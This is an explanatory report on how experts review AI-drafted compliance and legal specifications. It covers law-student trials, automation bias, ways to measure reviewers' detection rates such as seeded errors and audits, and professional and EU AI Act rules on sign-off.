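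San Francisco's Board of Supervisors passed the ordinance 7–4 in July, after the sponsors had restored several requirements, including reports on domestic violence and sexual harassment. Melgar argued that removing reports is a policy decision, according to Mission Local (2026). STARA had not necessarily made a mistake about any of the restored requirements. A lawyer can confirm that the law requires a report, but that doesn't give the lawyer the authority to decide that the city no longer needs it.

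The fictional company's 24-hour cap on investigations raises the same issue. The privacy lawyer can say whether the cap is compatible with Article 33(1). But a shorter cap means more notifications about incidents that turn out to be harmless, and whoever runs the business may need to decide whether to accept that.

Law firms have built similar arrangements for their clients. Simmons & Simmons' *Case study* (2026) describes a system that splits financial regulations into separate obligations and tags them by theme and priority. The model also gathers a bank's existing policies and controls for each obligation, and lawyers decide whether those are adequate. The firm says its lawyers check all the model's output, but it doesn't report how much they change or how long checking takes.

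### Trials of lawyers' productivity

Most controlled experiments on AI and legal work have used law students. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz), students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality improved, the weakest students gained most.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two newer tools on 127 students: OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and Vincent AI, a legal research product that retrieved sources before answering. Each student did two tasks with each tool and two without AI. The tools raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%.

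The quality of the work improved in four of the tasks, but not in drafting a non-disclosure agreement. LawNext (2025), reporting on an earlier version of the paper, adds that the work was clearer and better organised but not consistently more accurate. However, o1-preview did improve accuracy when the students analysed a single document they had been given. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 invented facts or sources, compared with three in work done with Vincent.

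These results are encouraging for specifications, but the tools did not improve quality in drafting an agreement, which is probably the closest of the six tasks to writing rules. A clearer draft that is no more accurate may also be harder to review, because its mistakes are less obvious.

### What happened when the AI was taken away

The 127-student trial measured work done with AI, so it couldn't show what the students had learned. Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, tested this with about 100 second- and third-year students at the University of Minnesota. They expected students who relied on AI at the start to do worse once they lost it. The students worked through four tasks on an unfamiliar area of property law:

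| Task | Time limit | Early-AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine five sources into a summary of the legal rule | 75 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a memo applying the rule to a client's situation | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise that memo | 20 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

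According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, the early-AI group finished the summary faster than the control group, and their work was 50% to 70% better. They did no worse on a multiple-choice test of how well they understood the rule. They then wrote better client memos, although neither group had AI for that task.

Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, explains the result in the American Arbitration Association podcast interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* Students who wrote better summaries also wrote better memos, and the advantage of early AI use disappeared once the researchers accounted for summary quality. Schwarcz concludes that AI helped the students understand the law.

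Another possible explanation is that the early-AI group had better notes rather than a better understanding. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a review by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, points out that the students could consult their own summaries while writing the memo. The multiple-choice test measures understanding better, and the researchers report only that early AI use did no harm on that test.

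The researchers told the students who used Gemini to read the sources, check the AI's summary against them and ask follow-up questions. The trial therefore provides little evidence about experts who read only the draft.

Students with weaker memos improved them when they revised them with Gemini, while those with stronger memos tended to make them worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted changes that made careful wording less precise. Chance may also have played a part, since a memo that gets a high mark partly by luck will tend to get a lower one next time, and no group revised without AI for comparison.

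In Schwarcz's earlier trial with o1-preview and Vincent, strong students benefited too, so the problem may lie in using AI to polish finished work. That would be a risky last step for a specification. An expert might choose "reasonably certain" after an hour's thought, and a model asked to improve the style could change it to "confirmed", so the time limit may start later.

### Whether reviewing wears away the skill it needs

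Some lawyers fear that reviewing will weaken the skill it depends on. A reviewer needs to know what a provision usually contains to notice a missing exception, and people learn this by working through many provisions. Today's experts learned by writing, so their success as reviewers is weak evidence that people who start their careers reviewing drafts will also succeed.

The opposite view is that good drafts teach the law faster, because a junior lawyer who starts with a clear outline of a regulation can spend more time on its difficult parts. The Minnesota trial gives this view some support. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) also cites supporting evidence from a call centre, where workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it.

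Call-centre workers, however, often find out within minutes whether an answer solved the problem. A privacy lawyer may wait years for a regulator's or court's ruling on when the 72 hours start, or may never get one. People learn less reliably from drafts that nobody corrects. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) also reports a less favourable result than the Minnesota trial. Students who had access to AI did about as well as others on an exam taken without it, but they attempted fewer practice questions.

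The disagreement is largely about timescale. The three-hour Minnesota experiment showed that using AI on one task need not harm performance on the next, but it was far too short to show the effects of years of reviewing. Bednar and colleagues warn that lawyers who delegate too much may lose the ability to work through a hard question, or never develop it. Schwarcz still considers this a serious risk and says there are no data on it.

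There is little evidence on practising experts, even for short-term effects. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) lists one earlier study with practising lawyers, in which four intellectual property specialists saved substantial time checking dataset licences. That study did not measure the change in accuracy. *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) cites a field study that gave legal aid professionals AI tools for a month. Ninety percent of respondents said they had become more productive, but people can misjudge their own productivity.

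Schwarcz expects senior lawyers to get more out of AI than juniors because they are better at judging its work, and to lose less skill because theirs is already established. His trials haven't tested either prediction, and doing so would take about 100 practising lawyers and a lot of money. Schwarcz also writes, in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, that correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than writing it directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers, though newer tools are changing this.

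A useful study would randomly assign regulatory specialists either to write specifications or to review AI drafts of them for several months. Each specialist would then write a specification for an unfamiliar provision without AI, and other experts would count the omissions.

### Training juniors when the model writes first

Schwarcz bans AI for first-year law students and introduces it in the second and third years because he thinks people need basic legal skills before they can judge a model's work. He admits he has no data to prove this. A compliance team could follow the same order.

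A new junior would begin by writing specifications for short provisions without a model, and a senior expert would correct them. For example, the junior could practice on Article 33(1), even though the company already has a specification for it. The junior would have to find the definition of a breach, decide what "aware" means and notice that the text sets no limit on investigations.

The junior could then start working with drafts, first listing the provision's requirements and writing down a view on any open terms. Explaining each difference between that list and the draft can show the junior what they misunderstood about the law and what kinds of errors the model makes. For example, either the junior or the model might have missed the duty to give reasons. A senior expert should review the lines the junior accepted as well as those the junior rejected, because a junior who accepts a correct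 line for a bad reason may accept a wrong one next time.

Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that Schwarcz advises practitioners to use AI on narrow, well-defined parts of a project, and only where they can assess and explain its reasoning. He also advises them to limit its use when they are tired or short of time. For a junior, this could mean reviewing one rule at a time, early in the project, rather than the whole specification just before release.

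All this takes up some of the time the model saves, and much of it has to be senior experts' time. Schwarcz suspects that many law firms don't care much about their lawyers' long-term development. A team that does care could have its juniors write a specification without AI every few months, each time for an unfamiliar provision. If they leave out more requirements than before, they need to go back to writing more of the drafts themselves.

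## How often reviewers miss errors and how to measure it

A senior expert can count the requirements a junior leaves out because the expert already knows the answer. When the expert signs off a new specification, nobody has an answer to compare it with. Some of the mistakes the expert misses will surface when a regulator or customer complains, but many never will. An organisation that wants to know its detection rate (the share of wrong items in a draft that the reviewer catches) therefore has to measure it deliberately.

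### Why a qualified person signs a wrong draft

Automation bias affects people even when they are trying hard. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes experiments in which participants sorted images into civilians and enemy combatants and chose whether to fire a missile. A robot then commented on each choice at random. Their first answers were mostly right, but they changed their minds in most cases where the robot disagreed. Colin Holbrook, one of the researchers, says participants believed the task mattered. In a survey of US banks by Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance software, 34% of respondents named automation bias as the greatest risk to their AI safety framework.

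Rewards and warnings only partly reduce the bias. In an experiment at the Wharton School, participants got feedback after each item and cash for correct answers. Both made them defer less to faulty AI, but neither stopped them from deferring altogether. Boston University researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. After the warning, students checked the summaries more often, but it had no significant effect on the mathematics. Some students said they trusted the AI at mathematics, and some blamed the time limit.

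Experts also have limited time. An expert with two working days, or 16 hours, to review 400 rules has 2.4 minutes per rule. That is enough time to compare "not later than 72 hours" with Article 33(1). But to check that the draft has left nothing out, the expert has to reread the Article, the definition in Article 4(12) and the EDPB's guidelines. A hurried expert will probably drop this check before any other.

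A model's mistakes read as smoothly as the rest of the draft, so the writing doesn't help reviewers find them either. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three consumer chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law and had them rate their own confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI rated its confidence at 9 or higher on all 19 of its wrong answers, ChatGPT on four of its seven, and Perplexity on nine of its 14. The researchers prompted the chatbots to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have inflated the scores. In one wrong answer, Perplexity invented a seven-day period for putting a breach right, where the statute requires 30 days' notice. Seven days is an ordinary legal time limit, so only a reader who checks the statute will notice the error.

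Omissions are even harder to notice, and they can outnumber inventions. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, reviewed 57 studies of software that drafts medical records, often from recorded consultations. Reported rates suggest that the drafts omit clinically relevant content from 3.45% of transcript sentences, while 1.47% of note sentences are invented.

People catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. The classic evidence comes from tasks that involve looking rather than reading. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock face and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when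 half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, because people who almost always find nothing learn to stop looking sooner.

Part of that effect may come from the speed of the task. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that people who could correct their last answer missed far fewer rare targets, which means many of the misses were hasty button presses. An expert reviewing a legal draft has longer to think, so the figures from these experiments don't transfer. But experts probably also miss more errors when errors are rare, because someone who has read 99 correct rules in a row is likely to read the hundredth less carefully.

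### Detection rates in comparable work

The nearest evidence on how much reviewers catch comes from medicine, academic peer review and legal education. The most encouraging figure is from O'Kane and colleagues, who found that human review cut the share of medical notes produced by speech recognition that had a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review therefore cleared nearly nine in ten of the faulty notes of such errors. But doctors know what they said, and a misheard word often looks wrong on the page. An expert reviewing a fluent legal draft has neither advantage, though the expert can always reread the law, while a doctor may have no recording to check. Nine in ten is therefore an optimistic guess for legal drafts.

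Speech-recognition errors can look plausible too. In one dental test in the same review, the software transcribed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day as an instruction to wear it for at least ten minutes. A wrong deadline in a compliance specification would look similarly plausible.

Doctors' own reports are harder to interpret because they cover only the errors the doctors noticed, so they can't yield a detection rate. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, 44% of the 141 users of AI note-taking tools said they find errors in 10–30% of the notes. About 41% said they correct nearly all their notes, and 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer.

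Research on AI-drafted replies to patients shows how much depends on expert review. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients and six radiation oncologists assessed them. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, which appears to summarize the same study, adds that 58% were safe to use without edits and that the errors tended not to come from wrong medical facts. A reviewer who checked only the facts would therefore have missed many of them. GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models probably write fewer dangerous replies, but their rarity makes them easier to miss.

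Peer review has produced the worst result. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw. GPT-4 could find some flaws of this kind. Academic reviewers judge whether a whole paper is new and important, usually without pay, and few of them check every step. A regulatory expert has a narrower task and should do much better, but the result shows that a qualified person's review of a document can be very weak evidence that it is correct.

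John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. More than half (52.6%) said they only sometimes cross-check AI answers, although 81.6% knew that citing invented cases in court can lead to contempt proceedings. Students who had come across several fake citations scored 4.2 out of 5 for how often they check, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. John and colleagues suggest that bad experiences make students more careful, but it could equally be that students who check more find more fakes. The survey used a convenience sample and recorded what students said they do, so it doesn't provide a detection rate for students or experienced lawyers.

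These figures don't support a single detection rate for regulatory experts. For planning, 70% is a reasonable assumption, close to the 67% of address defects that students with an AI assistant caught in the Stanford default-judgment experiment. A team should replace it with its own measurement as soon as it can.

### Signed work that went wrong

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government. The report reviewed the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. It cited academic works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher who knew the field and had no part in producing the report, noticed the false references. Anyone at Deloitte could have found them by looking them up. Deloitte issued a corrected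 version, which disclosed that the firm had used a language model, and the department said the recommendations had not changed.

People don't always start checking their work after being caught in an error. Scientific American reports that the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer whose briefs cited nonexistent cases. After learning that one filing contained an invented precedent, the lawyer promised it would not happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence", as one justice put it.

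Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has collected more than 1,400 cases from the past three years in which courts dealt with AI errors. The list was recently growing by 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. It can't show how often lawyers miss errors, because it includes people who represent themselves and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were correct. It also consists mostly of errors that an opponent or judge had a reason to look for, whereas a company's internal specification has no opponent reading it.

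Enhesa, a compliance vendor, surveyed 273 senior decision-makers at multinationals with at least 5,000 employees (EHS Today, *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines*, 2026). Forty percent of their teams always or often act on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review. Among teams that skip verification entirely, 37% reported a regulatory fine, compared with 13% of the others. Hodge's *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (2026) gives the same comparison.

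The survey shows only a correlation, despite the headline. An understaffed team may skip checks and also miss filing deadlines, and the fine may be for the missed deadlines. Companies in heavily regulated industries have more rules to automate and more regulators who can fine them. Some fines may predate the company's use of AI. Enhesa also has a commercial interest in the result. Checking probably prevents some fines, but this survey can't show how many.

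### The errors that remain

A simple formula connects the quality of the draft with the quality of the review. Let N be the number of rules, e the share that are wrong in the draft, and d the detection rate. The draft contains N × e wrong rules. The reviewer catches a share d of them, which leaves a share of 1 − d:

errors that remain = N × e × (1 − d)

Here are two examples with 400 rules. The second assumes that a better model makes fewer errors and that the expert, who now rarely finds any, catches a smaller share of them:

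| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rules wrong (e) | 10% | 2% |
| Wrong rules in the draft | 40 | 8 |
| Detection rate (d) | 70% | 50% |
| Errors caught | 28 | 4 |
| Errors that remain | 12 | 4 |
| Rules read for each error caught | about 14 | 100 |

The better model leaves fewer errors even though the review has become worse. Even with no review, it would leave eight, still fewer than 12. So an organisation may gain more from improving its drafts, for instance by giving the model the right list of inputs, than from urging its experts to concentrate. Urging them may not work because, as the last row shows, an expert may have to read 100 rules to find one mistake, which does little to keep them alert.

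The formula assumes that every correction is right and that the reviewer never makes a correct rule wrong. It gives a misplaced comma the same weight as a missed exception that might affect thousands of people. The result is also an average, so with eight errors each month and a 50% detection rate, the reviewer might miss two errors one month and six the next.

A team that counts wrong rows in the specification will not count requirements that are missing from it. N should therefore be the number of requirements the specification ought to contain, which somebody has to work out from the law.

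### Why a second reviewer may add little

Adding a second reviewer probably helps less than it would if the two reviewers missed errors independently. If each independently catches 70% of 40 errors, the first leaves 12 and the second leaves 30% of those, or 3.6 on average. This assumes the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other error, which is unlikely when both read the same draft.

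Suppose that 30 of the 40 errors are wrong lines, and each reviewer catches 90% of those. The other ten are missing requirements, and each reviewer, working from the draft, notices only 10% of them. Each person still catches 28 of the 40, or 70%, but the outcome is quite different:

| | In the draft | Left by one reviewer | Left by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong lines | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Missing requirements | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
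| Total | 40 | 12 | 8.4 |

Two reviewers leave more than twice as many errors as the simple calculation predicts, and nearly all the remaining errors are omissions. If the second reviewer instead starts from the law and so finds 70% of the missing requirements, only three errors remain.

Research on patient messages gives some evidence that a shared draft makes people's answers more alike. Hu and colleagues report that doctors' replies became more consistent with each other when the doctors had AI drafts. According to Harvard Medical School, replies that doctors wrote unaided differed significantly in content from both the AI's drafts and the replies doctors wrote with its help. Consistency is often welcome, but agreement between two experts is weaker evidence that they are right if both read the same draft than if they reached the same view separately.

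A shared draft can also spoil a common way of estimating hidden errors. If two people search independently, the overlap between their lists shows how thorough they were:

estimated total = (errors A found × errors B found) ÷ errors both found

Two independent reviewers who each find 28 errors would have about 19.6 in common on average, and the formula would give the correct total of 40. In the example with the shared draft, they would have about 24.4 in common, and the formula would give 32. Between them they would have found nearly 32 errors, so almost none would seem to be left, although about eight would remain.

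### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake that someone deliberately adds to material under review to measure the detection rate, then removes before release. In a draft on Article 33(1), a colleague might change "reasonably certain" to "confirmed", start the 72 hours at the breach itself, delete the duty to give reasons, or cite the EDPB for a 24-hour cap on investigations. If the reviewer then checks the draft as usual and catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, the measured detection rate is 70%.

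Twenty seeded errors are too few to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 14 of them, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 46% to 88%. If the true rate were at the lower end, the reviewer would have only a 2.5% chance of catching 14 or more, and if it were at the upper end, only a 2.5% chance of catching 14 or fewer. Catching 70 of 100 would narrow the interval to about 60% to 79%.

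The detection rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose the reviewer found 28 real errors in the same draft. If the detection rate is 70%, the draft contained 28 ÷ 0.7 = 40 errors, and 12 remain. At a rate of 88%, about four would remain, and at 46%, about 33. Reporting only the figure of 12 would overstate the precision of the estimate.

The estimate is useful only if the seeded errors resemble real ones. A misspelt article number is too easy to spot. The best source of seeded errors is the team's own record of mistakes that models have made, with omissions included in realistic proportion. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* used a similar approach to test AI tools rather than reviewers. The researchers scripted five medical consultations containing 20 deliberate interpreter errors, modelled on those in earlier studies, and checked which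 ones the AI copied into its notes. The errors were omissions, substitutions and additions, and the same mixture would suit a legal draft.

The team should report results separately for each type of error. A reviewer who catches nine of ten wrong lines and five of ten omissions has the same total as one who catches seven of each, but needs different help. The team must also count false alarms, because a reviewer who objects to every line will catch every seeded error.

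Another expert should confirm that each seeded error is actually wrong before it is used. For example, counting the deadline from the first alert may be a defensible reading of "aware", and a reviewer who accepts it with good reasons hasn't missed an error.

The number of seeds added at once also matters. A draft of 400 rules with eight real errors has 2% wrong. Adding twenty seeds would raise that to 7%, and a reviewer who keeps finding mistakes will stay more alert than usual, so the measured catch rate would be too high. It is better to add one or two seeds to each batch and combine the results over several months, even though the team has to wait longer for an answer.

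Someone other than the reviewer should keep the list of seeds and a clean copy of the draft. Before release, software can compare the approved text with the list and block any rule that still contains a seed, so that the measurement doesn't put mistakes into the product.

### Blind second drafting

In blind second drafting, another expert writes the specification for a sample of provisions from the legal text, without seeing the model's draft or the signed version. The team then compares the new specification with the signed one. This is the best way to find omissions, because the second expert has no draft that could seem complete. It also doesn't require anyone to invent realistic mistakes.

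The team should compare the results of the two specifications rather than their wording, because two sound specifications can look quite different, as the coders' rules did in the copyright experiment. The team can run the same test cases through both and examine those with different results. For Article 33(1), a notification sent at hour 80 without reasons for the delay would show whether one version omits the duty to give them. A third expert, who doesn't know which version is which, decides whether each difference is an error in the signed version, an error in the new one or a choice between defensible readings. The detection rate is the share of the model's original errors that the reviewer had already corrected.

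One practical weakness of this method is that the second expert may use a model without saying so. At ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, the organisers assigned some reviewers to a policy that prohibited any use of language models. Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers anonymously after the conference, and 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a model anyway. They often mentioned their workload or uncertainty about what the rules covered. If the second expert used the same model that wrote the original draft, the second draft would repeat many of the same mistakes and make the signed version look better than it is. The second expert therefore needs enough time to do the work without a model.

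Even an honest second draft won't reveal an error that both experts share. If neither knows about the 1971 regulation on time limits, both specifications will omit it. The method is also expensive because it brings back the cost of writing by hand. A team might use it for one provision in twenty, plus any provision where a mistake would affect many people.

### Audits of signed rules

Unlike seeding, which tests the reviewer, an audit measures how many errors remain in the rules the organisation has released. An auditor draws a random sample of signed rules and checks each one directly against the law. The share found to be wrong estimates e × (1 − d), which reflects both the drafting and the review. This is 3% with the weaker model above and 1% with the better one.

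An audit that finds no errors can still leave many wrong rules undetected. Suppose the auditor checks 60 rules and finds no errors. If p is the true share of wrong rules, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones is about (1 − p)^60. This falls to 5% when p is about 4.9%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of its rules are wrong. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. In a set of 400 rules, a 5% limit allows for up to 20 wrong ones. If 12 of the 400 were wrong, an audit of 60 would still find no errors about one time in seven.

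To show that no more than 1% of the 400 rules are wrong, a team would need to sample about 180 of them, nearly half the specification, and find no errors. The quick approximation gives 300, but it overstates the sample needed when the sample is a large part of the whole. Few teams will audit that many rules, so it may be better to combine small audits of many specifications, as long as the model and the review process haven't changed much between them.

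All this assumes that the auditor catches every error in the sample. If an auditor catches only 70% of errors and finds none in a sample of 60 rules, the team can rule out only error rates above about 7%. Auditors are subject to the same biases as reviewers, especially if they know that a respected colleague has signed the rule. They should form their own view from the law before seeing the signed rule or the signer's name, and the team can test them with seeded errors too.

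An audit should also record how serious each error is. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians evaluated 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. A compliance team could use the same scale to rate how many people an error would affect and how hard the damage would be to undo.

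Random sampling matters because managers who choose the rules for audit will tend to pick the ones people already worry about, which have probably had the most careful review. A team can also audit high-risk rules but should report those results separately.

### Approval rates and editing time

A high share of draft lines approved unchanged can mean that the model drafts well or that the expert misses errors. Many organisations will still be tempted to rely on this figure because their software already collects it. If 2% of the lines are wrong and the expert catches every error, the approval rate is 98% and no errors remain. If 10% are wrong and the expert catches a fifth of the errors, the rate is also 98%, but 32 errors remain in a draft of 400 lines.

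Low usage is just as ambiguous. In three studies of live hospital systems that Hu and colleagues reviewed, staff used between 12% and 36% of the AI's drafts. A doctor might ignore a draft because it is wrong or because typing two lines is quicker.

Editing time has similar problems. In another of those studies, doctors with AI drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and wrote longer messages. Some kept the draft's pleasantries but changed its substance. An expert can spend ten minutes improving the style of a rule about the 72-hour limit without noticing that the exception is missing. A colleague who notices may need only 20 seconds to add it.

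Ratings of review quality aren't much better as a measure. At ICML, reviewers who were allowed limited help from language models wrote reviews that were about 5.5–7% longer, and the people overseeing the process rated these slightly higher. Length explained part of the difference in ratings. Acceptance rates were almost the same under both policies, 27.0% and 26.5%. O'Kane and colleagues found that quality scores for clinical notes did not consistently match clinical safety, and that notes tended to score higher for organisation and readability than for accuracy.

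Timing data can prove that a review was inadequate, but even a long review time can't prove that it was good. If an expert approves 40 rules in two minutes, it's clear without seeding any errors that the expert didn't read them.

### Objections to seeding

Seeding takes time, and experts may object that it is wasted. If each of 20 seeds needs 15 minutes to write and confirm and five minutes of the reviewer's attention, the total is just under seven hours. That is little time for a team that signs hundreds of rules a year and has never measured its reviews, but seeding would make no sense for the fictional company with its seven-row table. That company should ask a second privacy lawyer to write the table from scratch, which might take an afternoon.

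The stronger complaint about seeding, that it deceives people whose work depends on trust, applies only if the organisation does it secretly. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, but screeners know that this happens and learn straight away whether an image was planted. A compliance team can likewise tell its experts in advance that some drafts contain seeded errors, then show them every one as soon as they finish the batch. The feedback may also teach them what they tend to overlook.

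How the organisation uses the results matters as much as disclosure. The ICML organisers hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who fed the papers to a language model. They identified several hundred such reviews and rejected papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the policy. That may be justified as enforcement, but it would be a bad way to run a measurement. If catching seeds affects experts' pay or careers, they have reason to hunt for seeds, warn each other about them and flag anything doubtful. And with only 20 seeds, an expert who caught 12 may be no worse than a colleague who caught 16. The team should use the combined figures to decide how much to review at once, which errors need a separate check and when to send a second expert back to the law.

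Telling experts that errors have been planted biases the measurement, because they read more carefully when they expect them. Their detection rate in an ordinary week may be lower. If the team plants errors all year, though, experts will always expect them, so the measured rate should be close to the usual one, and they will read with the same care for real errors.

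## What the law and professional rules ask of the person who signs

Suppose the fictional company's privacy lawyer signs the breach-notification table without noticing that it omits the duty to give reasons for a late notification. If the company then breaks Article 33(1), the regulator can fine the company, because the GDPR places the duty on the controller. The lawyer may have to answer to the employer and to the body that licenses lawyers. Most of the rules relevant to the signature were written for other situations, such as court filings or loan refusals, so it takes some work to see which apply.

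### Lawyers

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct that most US states have adopted in some form. Its Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies those rules to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but state regulators take such opinions seriously. Under the opinion, a lawyer must have a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and must check its output. How much checking is enough depends on the tool and the task. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer using AI to summarize a large set of contracts may not have to read them all if the lawyer has first read a smaller set in full and found the AI's summaries of those accurate.

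An article in the National Law Review calls this inconsistent, because the same opinion describes AI tools as "a rapidly moving target". The objection is a good one, since Claude Opus 4.6 answered the spacecraft cases differently in March and April 2026 under the same name. A team that wants to check less therefore has to keep repeating its test. It should also test the tool on drafting rules, because accurate summaries are weak evidence of how a model handles exceptions.

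Opinion 512 also says that lawyers may not rely solely on an AI tool for work that calls for professional judgment. Deciding when a company becomes "aware" of a breach calls for that judgment, so a lawyer can't adopt the model's answer just because its earlier drafts were accurate.

New York's courts have a more specific rule. The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the state's court rules (22 NYCRR) from 1 June 2026. Part 161 allows lawyers and parties to use AI to prepare court papers, and its policy is that they should not have to disclose that use. Individual judges may adopt its model rule, which requires anyone who uses AI to "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Their signature certifies that they did so, and the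 court can sanction them if they didn't. According to Mondaq's *The More Things Change the More They Stay the Same*, the committee that proposed a rule on AI use said the rule created no new duty, because signers already had to ensure their papers were accurate.

Part 161 covers briefs, pleadings and other documents prepared for submission to a court, but not evidence. It therefore does not cover the company's specification, even if the company produces the table in a lawsuit to show how it handles breaches. It would cover a brief defending the table. The model rule's certificate is also narrow. A brief that cites only genuine law but omits a controlling exception contains nothing fabricated, though its author may have broken other professional duties.

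English law goes further in this respect. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court said that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their professional work, such as advising clients. A lawyer who uses AI research to advise a company on Article 33(1) would have to do the same.

In the EU, the signer may be the company's data protection officer instead of a lawyer. The GDPR requires this officer to advise the company and monitor its compliance, and it protects the officer's independence. An officer who adopts the table would later have to monitor their own decision. It is safer for the officer to give written advice and for a manager or company lawyer to sign.

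### Tax and finance

US tax advisers have a similar duty of care that doesn't depend on the technology they use. Circular 230, the Treasury's rules for people who represent taxpayers before the IRS, requires due diligence in preparing returns and other documents. Written advice must rest on reasonable assumptions about the facts and the law, and an adviser may rely on someone else's work only if doing so is reasonable. It is less clear that these duties cover an expert who approves a rule for tax software, because that expert isn't advising any particular taxpayer.

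In finance, the US brokerage regulator FINRA reminded firms in 2024 that its existing rules, including the duty to supervise, apply when they use generative AI. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a closer model for signing a specification, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood and omits nothing whose absence would make it misleading. They also state that they have evaluated whether the company's controls work. Unlike New York's model rule, this certificate covers omissions and the quality of the checking.

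### Whether a drafting tool is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules on human oversight, but they apply only to AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop these systems. They must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and reject or reverse what it produces. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

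Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. This amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

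Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, public benefits and the administration of justice. The list is exhaustive, and drafting a company's breach-notification rules isn't on it. The fictional company's tool is therefore very unlikely to be high-risk.

Expert sign-off doesn't by itself take an AI system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that classification depends on the system's purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. A provider can claim an exemption if the system only does something limited, such as a narrow procedural task, preparation for an assessment, or improving work that a person has already finished, but never if the system profiles people.

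The Commission's examples show where it draws the line:

| What the tool does | User | Draft classification |
|---|---|---|
| Answers legal questions about one applicant's claim for care benefits | Case handler | High-risk, although the case handler decides |
| Supplies existing facts, such as the applicant's age | Case handler | Exempt |
| Lists relevant provisions and guidelines without assessing the case | Case handler | Could be exempt as preparation |
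| Suggests how the law applies to the facts of a case | Judge | High-risk |
| Searches case law by keyword | Judge | Generally not high-risk |
| Points out factual questions that a judge's finished draft doesn't address | Judge | Exempt |
| Helps prepare documents for a court | A party's lawyer | Not high-risk under the justice heading |

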